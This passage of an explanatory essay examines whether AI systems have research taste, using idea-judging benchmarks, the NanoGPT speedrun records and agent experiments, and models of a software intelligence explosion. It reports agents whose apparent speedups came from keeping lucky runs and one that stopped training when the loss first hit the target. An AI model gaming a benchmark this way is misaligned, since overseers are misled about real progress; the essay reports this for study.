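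The test does not cover choosing a problem or running experiments on many chips at once. Jaffe and Sherburn still estimate what would happen if every part of taste improved as quickly as the part they measured. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Model's builders, the chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and its assumption is hard to defend for the choice of paradigm, since the test found no inventions from which to estimate a trend.

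### Judging ideas without running them

Other tests cover the choice of problem or approach. They use later publications or expert opinions as the right answer because they have no experimental score.

In late 2025, researchers tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gain citations. They chose 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and had models compare descriptions of the approaches, without the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as badly as weaker open models. The test has the usual problems of measuring research by citations, and it included no complete failures, because every paper had at least 20 citations. It is also unclear whether human experts would have done better.

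*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with papers published in 2026. Six language models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. They chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the real papers, with the largest gap in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

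A prediction can also match later papers because it is vague. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had models predict up to five ideas at a time across 52 topics. The small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but a separate assessment found that their forecasts were broader. A prediction that researchers will "improve reasoning with better feedback" is more likely to match a later paper than a prediction of a detailed method, but it is much less useful to someone planning an experiment. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the difference in scores came from breadth.

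*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated them. At first, a rater's preference between two proposals matched other raters' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The raters then discussed their disagreements in pairs. About 17% of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal, 23% from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a rater was confident and saw a large difference in quality. They estimate that other researchers agree with the rater's choice on 77% of these.

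The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the answers, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of more than guessing, because if all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to think for longer, and it improved by as much when it had to score one proposal at a time. Both results would be surprising if it were only guessing.

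The models had difficulty partly because they often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question that researchers had written or generated to prompt it. Their instructions, like the raters', said not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. Removing the question improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

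A model that disagrees with experts may still be right. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) allows for this when comparing models' choices with the future work proposed in 19 machine learning papers. It records whether a model agrees with the authors, consistently prefers something else, or changes its choice when the options are reordered. Only the last is clearly a fault. A consistent preference for something else could be bad taste or a good idea that the authors missed, and finding out which would require an experiment.

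### Whether learned taste would favour familiar ideas

Developers could use past judgements to train AI systems to have better taste. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of two ideas did better on public leaderboards, and these models matched or beat frontier models. The paper suggests using such predictors to reward AI agents for promising ideas, but it hasn't yet tested how well they would choose ideas. Another possible source of training data is *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with reviewers' scores for soundness.

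A predictor trained on this kind of data would probably favour familiar ideas, even if every past judgement was fair. Leaderboards and reviews contain only ideas that somebody thought worth submitting, so the predictor has many examples of small changes to existing methods and few or no examples of new paradigms. A cautious predictor will give an unfamiliar idea a score close to the average, and an agent that always picks the highest-scoring idea will then never try it. The agent could set aside some experiments for ideas whose value is hard to predict, but this would lower its average success rate.

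Judging proposals by whether they match later papers has a similar problem. A system that proposed the Transformer in 2014 would have scored nothing against the papers of 2015. Baig and colleagues also saw a small example of the bias when they showed models some of the experts' earlier preferences. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such rules may help predict what the researcher will say about the next proposal, but they are a poor way to recognise a good technique that nobody has used before.

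*IdeaTaste* found that the AI proposals furthest from human work got the worst reviews, which is some evidence that favouring familiar ideas does little harm at present. But reviewers may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas, and a group of proposals that is poor on average can still contain a few excellent ones. Training on experimental results would avoid the reviewers' preferences but create a different bias. If the experiments resembled those in TasteVal, a model would learn to prefer ideas that show a benefit within 40 hours on one chip.

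## How large the improvements found by AI systems have been

TasteVal scores research decisions on tasks its designers set. The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to measuring real progress, because people and AI systems try to improve the same program under the same rules, and one public table lists every record. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 on the web corpus FineWeb, as fast as they can. They can't alter the stream of training text, so the contest doesn't measure improvements in data. Records are based on time instead of FLOP, so a program can set one just by making better use of the chips.

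### How concentrated the speedrun's gains are

The contest began in May 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes. By March 2026, the contest's table had 77 entries and the time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) gives the times and contents of the first 21 records. The table below shows the five largest of these, a software upgrade, and three entries by AI systems, with each one's share of the 31-fold improvement, measured on a log scale.

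| Record | Change | Time before and after | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Four changes to the architecture and starting values | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 11.1% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 minutes | 10.4% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to program attention | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 10.4% |
| 9 | Skip connections and two smaller changes | 10.8 to 8.2 minutes | 8.0% |
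| 3 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 6.7% |
| 7 | Upgrade to a new version of PyTorch | 13.1 to 12.0 minutes | 2.5% |
| 69 | Aster (AI) | 96.8 to 95.2 seconds | 0.5% |
| 32 | Hiverge (AI) | 1.3% less time | 0.4% |
| 60 | Locus (AI) | 0.9% less time | 0.3% |

The five largest of the 76 improvements account for 47% of the log gain, whereas the top five would account for about 24% on average if the improvements came from an exponential distribution. The gains look heavy-tailed even on a log scale mostly because the early improvements were larger. The first 20 raised speed by an average of about 15% each, and the next 56 by about 1.3%. Within the first 20, the top five account for 59% of the log gain, close to the 58% expected from an exponential distribution.

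The later gains look fairly even too. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by each of 16 changes. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, 19 from machine learning and 9 from engineering, and no single change saved more than 4 seconds.

The early records brought large improvements because contestants were catching up with published research. In an April note, METR (2026) used an AI coding assistant to help classify each record by where its main idea came from. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times, so inventions account for only about 14% of the total speedup on a log scale. METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate contributions gave a 21-fold speedup, or 89% of the log gain. One of them was record 12, which cut training time by 30%,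 mainly by moving the program to a newly released library.

Muon is the best-known invention from the speedrun. An optimizer normally changes a matrix of parameters much more in some directions than in others, and Muon makes the changes roughly equal in all directions. The exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications. Jordan estimates that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each training example, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

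Muon's rank depends on how the records are grouped. It comes fifth in the table, but record 4 consisted of improvements to Muon, and record 6 spread Muon's extra work across the chips. Muon's original record and these two have a combined log share of 14%, more than any other item. Record 5, by contrast, bundled four changes, each of which would have a share of about 3% if they contributed equally.

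The speedrun looks like an accumulation of modest steps when all its records are counted, but Muon stands out much more among inventions alone. It was the only invention in the first 20 records, and METR classed a third of the later ones as inventions, which makes about 20 in all. Muon's record, the third, supplied about half of the inventions' combined log gain, whereas the largest of 20 draws from an exponential distribution would supply 18% on average. Muon did have the advantage of arriving early, when training still took half an hour and there was more to gain.

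### Four AI entries and what they changed

The official history credits AI systems with four records up to April 2026, each shared with a human contributor. Hiverge's system improved how the chips divide the work and changed how information skips between layers. Intology's Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics chip. Aster made existing kernels use memory more efficiently. Dualverse AI's Station raised the lowest learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

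*Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports that the Aster system cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in only eight rounds of changes, and also gives the figures for Hiverge and Locus. The entries from Aster, Hiverge and Locus together have a log share of about 1.1%. The PyTorch upgrade in record 7, which involved no research by the contestants, contributed more than twice as much.

That comparison is unfair to the AI systems because they entered after most of the easy gains had been made. Their improvements of 0.9% to 1.6% are ordinary for the period, when the average record was a 1.3% improvement. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took more than ten times as much human labour in this period as before record 19, and that Aster's contribution would have taken a person about 26 hours. Nobody has published how much was spent on the AI systems' entries, how many attempts failed, or how much guidance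 people gave the systems.

METR classed all four as imported or adapted, and found no deep ideas or breakthroughs among them. This is weak evidence that AI systems are less inventive than people. If a third of human records from this period were inventions, four chosen at random would include no inventions about one time in five.

A fifth result came in June, when Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's system had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. This 2.8% gain is larger than those of Hiverge, Locus and Aster, and about twice the average gain from human records in the later period.

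### What the contest's maintainer thought of the agents' ideas

A record in the table shows only that a change made this program faster. To find out whether AI agents' changes were useful in other ways, METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the main changes Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made in its experiments. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but those accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

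The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's new data loader, which saved about 0.4%. The agent found the opportunity by examining how long each training step took. Opus 4.8's best change shortened training by about 60 steps by giving a larger share of the steps to the final stage, in which the model reads longer texts. The maintainer rejected some changes as brittle, including one that stopped training the first time the loss reached the target. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", which could set a record but would be less useful for other models.

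Some apparent gains were not real. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but when METR tested their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting program. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the best score will tend to select a lucky run. If 650 variants were all as fast as the original and their measured times varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best would appear about 0.9% faster, which is as large as some of the official AI records. METR therefore re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

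### Giving agents more room to improve

Researchers can allow for the AI systems' late arrival by starting them from an older program. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) was the first test of this kind, and it turned the early records, except the PyTorch upgrade, into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received one record's program and tried to match the speed of the next. If the old program took 10 minutes and the new one 8, an agent that reached 9 minutes had recovered half of the improvement. Some agents also received a hint, which could be pseudocode, a description in words, or a short paper explaining the change.

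The agents used models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they struggled to reproduce the records even with detailed hints. They often couldn't implement an idea that someone else had already found and explained, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

Newer models are much better at this, but the old records have become a poor test of discovery because they may be in the models' training data. METR found signs of this when it started its agents from record 12. Intology's more recent NanoGPT-Bench gives agents no internet access and about 2.7 days on eight H100s. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents in that test recovered less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months.

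Prime Intellect's own experiment, published in August 2026, gave agents more time and used newer models. It consisted of 153 attempts by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started with a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which the contest had not yet accepted, needed 2,600. The agents had no internet access, but they knew a better method existed. The table shows the best run for six of the models.

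| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, which is about eleven times Aster's gain on a log scale. It made half of this gain in the first day and the other half over the next week. METR's six agents did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5, so their results of 1% to 1.5% probably understate what current models can do in the speedrun.

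The table somewhat overstates how well the models did. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's whole improvement. The measure also excludes the time each step takes, so an optimizer could do well here and still be too slow to set a record in the main contest.

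### Similar ideas, unequal results

Almost all the models in Prime Intellect's experiment found the same kinds of improvement. They rescaled the optimizer's updates, limited the size of the parameters, kept the learning rate high for longer and averaged the parameters near the end of training. All of these resemble published methods, and no run produced a fundamentally new one. Even if each run had a 2% chance of producing one, 153 independent runs would produce none about one time in twenty. The result therefore doesn't rule out rare inventions, and neither does the absence of inventions in TasteVal.

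The stronger models got more out of the same ideas. Weaker ones often rejected an idea after a single run, or took a crash caused by their own code as proof that the idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful kind of normalization because of its own scaling errors. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with three random seeds and retested old ideas after changing the rest of the program. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalization had made them useless.

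When changing one thing at a time stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone, and found some that improved results together. Testing all 780 possible pairs of 40 changes eight times each would take more than 6,000 runs, so good guesses about which pairs might work still save a lot of computation.

The experiment also tested whether agents would check what they were told. Their instructions deliberately didn't mention that two runs with the same random seed give slightly different results, and gave a slightly high estimate of the variation between runs. In about 100 agent runs, 62 agents measured the variation themselves, and 42 discovered that it was smaller between runs with the same seed. Those agents could then detect smaller improvements without extra runs by comparing two methods on the same seed. TasteVal's reviewers found this habit of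 checking in the strongest human experts, but rarely in Fable 5.1.

Some agents also used calculations that took little compute to decide what to test. Kimi K3 built a numerical model of Muon's approximation and found new constants that made it almost exact. But it needed a real training run to learn that this did not make Muon a better optimizer. The loss rose slightly, from 3.2868 to 3.2890.

In an earlier Prime Intellect experiment with about 10,000 training runs, agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Prime Intellect removed internet access for the later experiment, partly because it suspected agents were relying too much on existing entries. The models became slightly more creative, but new ideas were still very rare. Prime Intellect can't tell whether they were rare because the models are limited or because the contest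 rewards small, quick gains.

### Larger factors from weaker starting points

Outside the speedrun, companies report gains of 1.3-fold to more than 190-fold. The largest come from tasks where the starting program had the most room for improvement.

Recursive also tested its system on autoresearch, a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent improves a small language model that trains for five minutes on one GPU. The result to beat came from a community of several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. The community's program needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result. On a log scale, this improvement is about nine times the company's gain in the speedrun. Recursive's program included changes to the architecture, attention, optimizer and compiler settings, and one of the largest gains came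 from a better short-term memory for the preceding text. In a second test, the system started from a basic Transformer and again did better than the community. Recursive cautions that its models may have already learned many of the necessary techniques.

Aster's largest claimed saving is on a neuroscience task, predicting activity across the brain of a larval zebrafish. The best human-designed model trained for 36 hours on 16 A100 chips. Bicker reports that Aster found a program that matched its accuracy with less than 1/190 of the compute. The ratio seems to compare 576 chip-hours with three hours on a single T4, a slower chip, so the saving in FLOP may be even larger. But the human-designed model may have been far from the efficient baseline that a compute-equivalent gain requires. An earlier AI system had already reached a lower error under similar time limits. The figure also excludes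 the two and a half days Aster spent searching.

Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude can make training code run about 52 times faster. This is more than the speedrun's total speedup over two years. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's internal test of automated research as optimizing a model on a CPU node. If the figure comes from that test, it measures how much faster Claude can make one small program, not how much compute Anthropic saves in training a frontier model. A program that uses 1% of a processor's capacity can become 50 times faster by using 50%, without any new learning method.

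AI systems have also improved code that experts had already worked on heavily. Aster reduced the running time of a kernel used to predict protein structures to 1,114 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human version and 1,161 for the best earlier AI version. Recursive reports closing an average of 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated hardware limit across 235 kernels. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has also made kernels faster. Its best-known result is a new algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, the first advance on that problem in decades. This is a real mathematical discovery, but it reduces the work needed for a known calculation rather than giving models a new way to learn.

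The table compares the main results as factors.

| System and task | Factor | Kind of change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, speedrun | 1.015 | Mostly training schedule and settings | METR |
| Aster, speedrun | 1.017 | Chip code | The contest, under its rules |
| Fable 5, fewest training steps | 1.21 | Optimizer and schedule | Prime Intellect |
| Recursive, autoresearch | 1.3 | Many changes to the model, optimizer and code | Recursive |
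| Claude, training code | About 52 | Faster code | Anthropic |
| Aster, zebrafish brain | Over 190 | New program for a specialised model | Aster's developer |

### Whether any of these is a large innovation

Fable 5's and Recursive's gains are small by the sizes Amodei used for compute multipliers, and each comes from many changes combined. The two largest improvements are much harder to interpret because they may mostly reflect a poor starting point. None of these results comes close to the Transformer, which greatly improved on well-developed methods for a task that many researchers were working on.

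But a small speedup in a small model can still come from a large innovation. Muon's record made the speedrun only 1.26 times faster, less than the 1.3 that Recursive reports. The record table would not have distinguished it from the tuned learning rate or the library that beat it. People recognised its importance because it worked elsewhere. Muon set its record in October 2024, and by September 2025 Zhao and colleagues could cite evidence that it helped to train much larger models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have since used it.

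Nobody is known to have adopted Recursive's short-term memory in a large model, but this is weak evidence against it because Recursive announced its results less than four months ago. Time matters less for judging the kernel improvements, because the savings from a faster way to load numbers into an H100 are unlikely to grow and may disappear with the next chip or a change in the shape of the model. Researchers can already be fairly confident that Aster's speedrun entry is not as important an innovation as Muon.

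A test at a larger scale could provide some evidence sooner. In October 2024, Jordan applied the speedrun program to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the original size. Training the model to match GPT-2's score on HellaSwag cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a factor of 2.5. In the speedrun itself, the same program was about 3.5 times faster than the original. The two figures use different measures, but they suggest that much, but not all, of the gain carried over to the larger model. Repeating this test with one AI-found change at a time would show whether each change's benefit grew, held steady or shrank.

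An idea that helps only large models would never set a record in the speedrun, so an agent trying to win would discard it. Human contestants have the same incentive, but they can also borrow ideas from research on larger models, as several did. An AI system that runs all its experiments in contests like this has no comparable reason to keep an idea that makes the small model slower.

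## What each pattern of progress implies for automated AI research

AI agents have so far improved models mainly by refining known methods, and none of their results is clearly a large innovation. How much this limits their effect on the pace of progress depends on where future gains come from.

### The argument from a few large ideas

The pessimistic argument about automated research has four premises:

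1. Most past gains came from a few large ideas.
2. Most future gains will also come from a few large ideas.
3. Finding such ideas takes research taste, which extra experiments can't replace.
4. AI systems lack this taste.

If all four are true, automation will speed up only the small gains.

The history of language models supports the pessimists' view of past gains, though less firmly than it first appears. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the log gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023, but this figure depends on a long extrapolation. Their share is 55% on the wider count that includes better data and training for reasoning. Large ideas together would still make up 73% of that count if training for reasoning is one of them.

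Two or three cases are a poor guide to how often large ideas will appear. Forethought imagines pools of ideas that open up as training budgets grow, because researchers can't see the value of a scale-dependent idea until they can train a large enough model. The pool that opens at 10^32 FLOP might be much richer than today's, or much poorer. This picture gives reason to trust past trends less, but no particular reason to expect slower progress.

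A third large idea could be worth more than nine years of progress at threefold a year. If a new architecture improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, its gain would roughly double for every tenfold increase in compute, reaching around 27,000-fold at 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest current training runs. This calculation extrapolates the fitted curves even further than Gundlach and colleagues do, and nobody knows whether such an architecture exists.

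Experiments can partly replace taste. They help most when a few ideas hold most of the value, provided the researcher's candidates include those ideas. Larger experiments also help. Forethought points out that an idea that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if researchers first tried it years later with much more compute, and recognising a gain that large takes very little taste. But this helps only if budgets keep growing, and somebody still has to think of the idea.

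The evidence that AI systems lack taste is mixed. In TasteVal, the best model matched the best experts with less than half the compute, but the test can't show which is more likely to find an innovation as important as the Transformer.

Finding a new paradigm might also make AI systems worse at research for a while. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax" in its essay on data bottlenecks. Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote, and a new architecture would start with none of these. A person might understand it after reading one paper, but models need far more examples to learn something new. Models could write the missing tutorials and programs themselves, but this would take time and compute.

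Forethought argues that this delay would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and the delay makes each take 50% longer, they will take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still faster than the one before. The argument holds only if the percentage added stays roughly constant or falls. If each new paradigm were further from anything people had written about, that percentage could rise and cancel the acceleration.

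Even if all four premises are true, automation could still help with large ideas indirectly, because people could propose ideas and have agents test them. Forethought guesses that once an AI company's systems could make as much progress alone as its human researchers could alone, the two together might be about ten times as productive as either, because they have complementary strengths. No experiment supports the figure of ten, but the pessimistic argument leaves out this kind of cooperation.

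### The argument from many small improvements

Optimists expect progress to come mostly from small improvements that agents can find and test with few resources. More agents would then bring proportionally more progress. For this to happen, small improvements must account for a large share of total progress, they must not run out, and they must still help when combined.

Data work is the strongest support for a large share, since better training text seems to have brought large gains in modest steps. Greenblatt argues that such steps suit automated researchers, which is persuasive where a quick test can show whether a new dataset helps. Reinforcement learning environments are the sets of tasks and automatic checks that models practise on. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI systems could set off a software intelligence explosion just by building better ones, though it doesn't know how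 far this could go.

But improving data may become harder. Much current work filters human text or pays experts to demonstrate their skills, which brings training data closer to the level of the best people. Forethought expects progress to slow once models pass that level, because AI systems will then have to produce better examples than any that exist. It doesn't expect progress to stop, since designing a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Some data is already close to the best human level, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the overall slowdown may be small.

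Small improvements to a given program can also run low, as they do for the agents in the apple-picking model. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people found the easiest improvements early, but the human labour needed for each further 1% improvement then stayed roughly level, so people, at least, have not run out of improvements to find.

Improvements can also overlap. Combining the four small changes between the Retro and modern Transformers gave 22% to 78% of the sum of their separate log gains, depending on which of Gundlach and colleagues' measurements one uses. If the extra improvements that agents found overlapped to the same degree, finding them ten times faster would bring only 2.2 to 7.8 times as much progress.

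### How much faster total progress would be

Suppose that small improvements supply 12% of log progress, large ideas supply the other 88%, and automation makes the small improvements arrive ten times faster. If the original rate of progress is 1, the new rate is

0.88 + 10 × 0.12 = 2.08.

If small improvements supply half of the progress, the new rate is 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5.

The two rates can be added because the gains multiply, which means their logarithms add. A better data filter raises efficiency by the same percentage whether or not anyone also finds a new architecture. If efficiency now triples each year, progress at 2.08 times the current rate would mean an almost tenfold gain a year, and 5.5 times the current rate would mean about 420-fold. So even the pessimistic share of 12% is compatible with a large acceleration if agents find small improvements ten times faster and don't run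 out of them.

The result is very different if large ideas and refinements take turns. Suppose researchers can't refine a method before someone invents it, and nobody finds the next large idea until the refinements are finished. If refinement takes 12% of the time, doing it ten times faster reduces the total time from 1 to 0.88 + 0.012, or 0.892, so progress becomes only 1.12 times as fast. Even instant refinement would make progress only 1.14 times as fast.

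| Share from small improvements | Total rate if both continue at once | Total rate if they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.08 | 1.12 |
| 32% | 3.88 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.82 |

The middle row counts all data improvements as small but leaves out reasoning training. In practice, the two kinds of progress partly overlap in time. Some researchers can look for a new architecture while others tune the old one, but nobody could have tuned the Transformer's position encoding before the Transformer existed.

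The boost from automation would end when the refinements ran out. Suppose that a large idea appears every five years and opens up enough refinements to last until the next. Its own benefits arrive steadily as compute grows. With automation, the refinements last only half a year. If refinements account for 12% of progress, the rate of progress would be 2.08 times the pre-automation rate for the first six months and 0.88 times that rate for the next four and a half years. Total progress after five years would be the same, because automation would have brought each refinement forward by a little over two years on average without adding any.

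In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They describe two ways a growth spurt can end. First, an algorithm may be close to its natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Second, the work may include a part that AI can't improve. If a training run spends half of its compute on each of two processes, and AI reduces the compute needed for only one of them by a factor of ten, the total falls by a factor of 1.8. Eliminating that process entirely would only halve the total. They expect AI to help more with tasks where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster, than with designing new architectures.

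Speeding up small improvements could also free people to work on large ones. If researchers had been spending half their time on small improvements, and large ones arrived twice as fast once they stopped, the total rate with the 12% share would be 2 × 0.88 from large improvements plus 1.2 from small ones, or 2.96. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers spending twice as much time looking for the next large improvement would often duplicate each other's work.

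Overlap, by contrast, lowers the rate. With the range estimated from the Retro experiments, the rate for the 50% share would be between 1.6 and 4.4 instead of 5.5.

### Returns to software research

In the example so far, automation raises the rate once, by a fixed amount. In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement would also make the AI researchers better or more numerous. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They assume that AI systems can do all AI research and that the amount of computer hardware stays fixed.

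In their model, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. The returns to software research, r, measure the balance between these two effects. Doubling all the research ever done multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency quadruples if r is 2 and rises by a factor of about 1.4 if r is 0.5. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

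The threshold follows from a standard equation in growth economics. Let A be software efficiency and E the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where β says how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ says how much extra effort helps at any one time. With full automation and fixed hardware, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r.

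*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this model with estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1.

Averaging over the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues project that if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

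Training time could be such a bottleneck. In this calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, whereas training a frontier model can take three months or more. One new model could bring several doublings at once, and developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. But the smooth curve assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately.

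When r is above 1, the standard equation predicts that efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can't happen if each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time, no matter how much each cycle achieves. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so the result rules out infinite efficiency without ruling out a dangerous acceleration.

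The equation also doesn't distinguish large ideas from small ones. A steady β fits a large supply of small improvements that gradually become harder to find. If progress depends on a few large ideas, r might be above 1 while AI systems work through the consequences of one idea, then fall far below 1 until they find another. An average over years that included the Transformer would hide this variation.

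### Gains from compute credited to research

Economists usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay on software progress and worked on the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, now argues that this method overstates the contribution of research. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may have come from running scale-dependent methods with more compute. Because the number of researchers was rising over the same years, the method would attribute those gains to research.

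Gundlach and colleagues' imagined series of Transformers is an extreme case. It includes no new discoveries, yet its efficiency rises by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. If the number of researchers tripled every year, the estimated r would be log(1.63)/log(3), or 0.44, even though the true return to research was zero.

These gains would be missing on fixed hardware. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve the central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95, all below the threshold. Even these estimates could be too high, because almost all of the progress at constant compute came from a single step, from the LSTM to the Transformer, as Forethought also notes.

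Ho also gives a reason to revise r upwards. The usual estimates assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, but he now thinks tenfold is closer. With the same growth in research effort, the faster rate would roughly double r and offset the halving, though he is unsure how fast progress was before the recent growth in post-training. Overall, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year.

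Ho discusses two ways around the problem. AI systems might find ideas that scale much better than current ones, even if they look poor in small models, or they might find a very large number of improvements that work equally well at any scale. He suspects both are hard, since otherwise people would probably have found such improvements already. This argument is stronger for small improvements, which thousands of people are looking for, than for large ones. Researchers worked on language models for years before finding the Transformer, so people can miss a large improvement for a long time.

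The bias may also be smaller for data improvements, which could raise performance without more compute. Ho notes that models kept improving during a recent year when training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But the effect of data may also depend on scale, so some data progress might not continue on fixed hardware.

Compute might not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips, which allow better AI. Scale-dependent gains would then continue, but more slowly, because chips and data centres take years to build.

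### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training.

How many ideas this allows a lab to test depends on how large a reliable test has to be.

| Compute per test, as a share of the final runs | Number of tests |
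|---|---|
| 0.001% | 900,000 |
| 1% | 900 |
| 10% | 90 |

Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers once AI systems reach expert level. If one test needs 0.001% of the final runs' compute, about two researchers would share each test. If it needs 10%, more than 20,000 would. They could still choose better tests and learn more from each result, but most could not run their own experiments.

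In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute for experiments, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

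More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves. Suppose a tenfold gain lets a lab repeat an old experiment with a tenth of the compute. The same gain gives the next frontier model ten times the effective compute. If a useful test needs 1% of that model's compute, the lab can still run only 900 tests.

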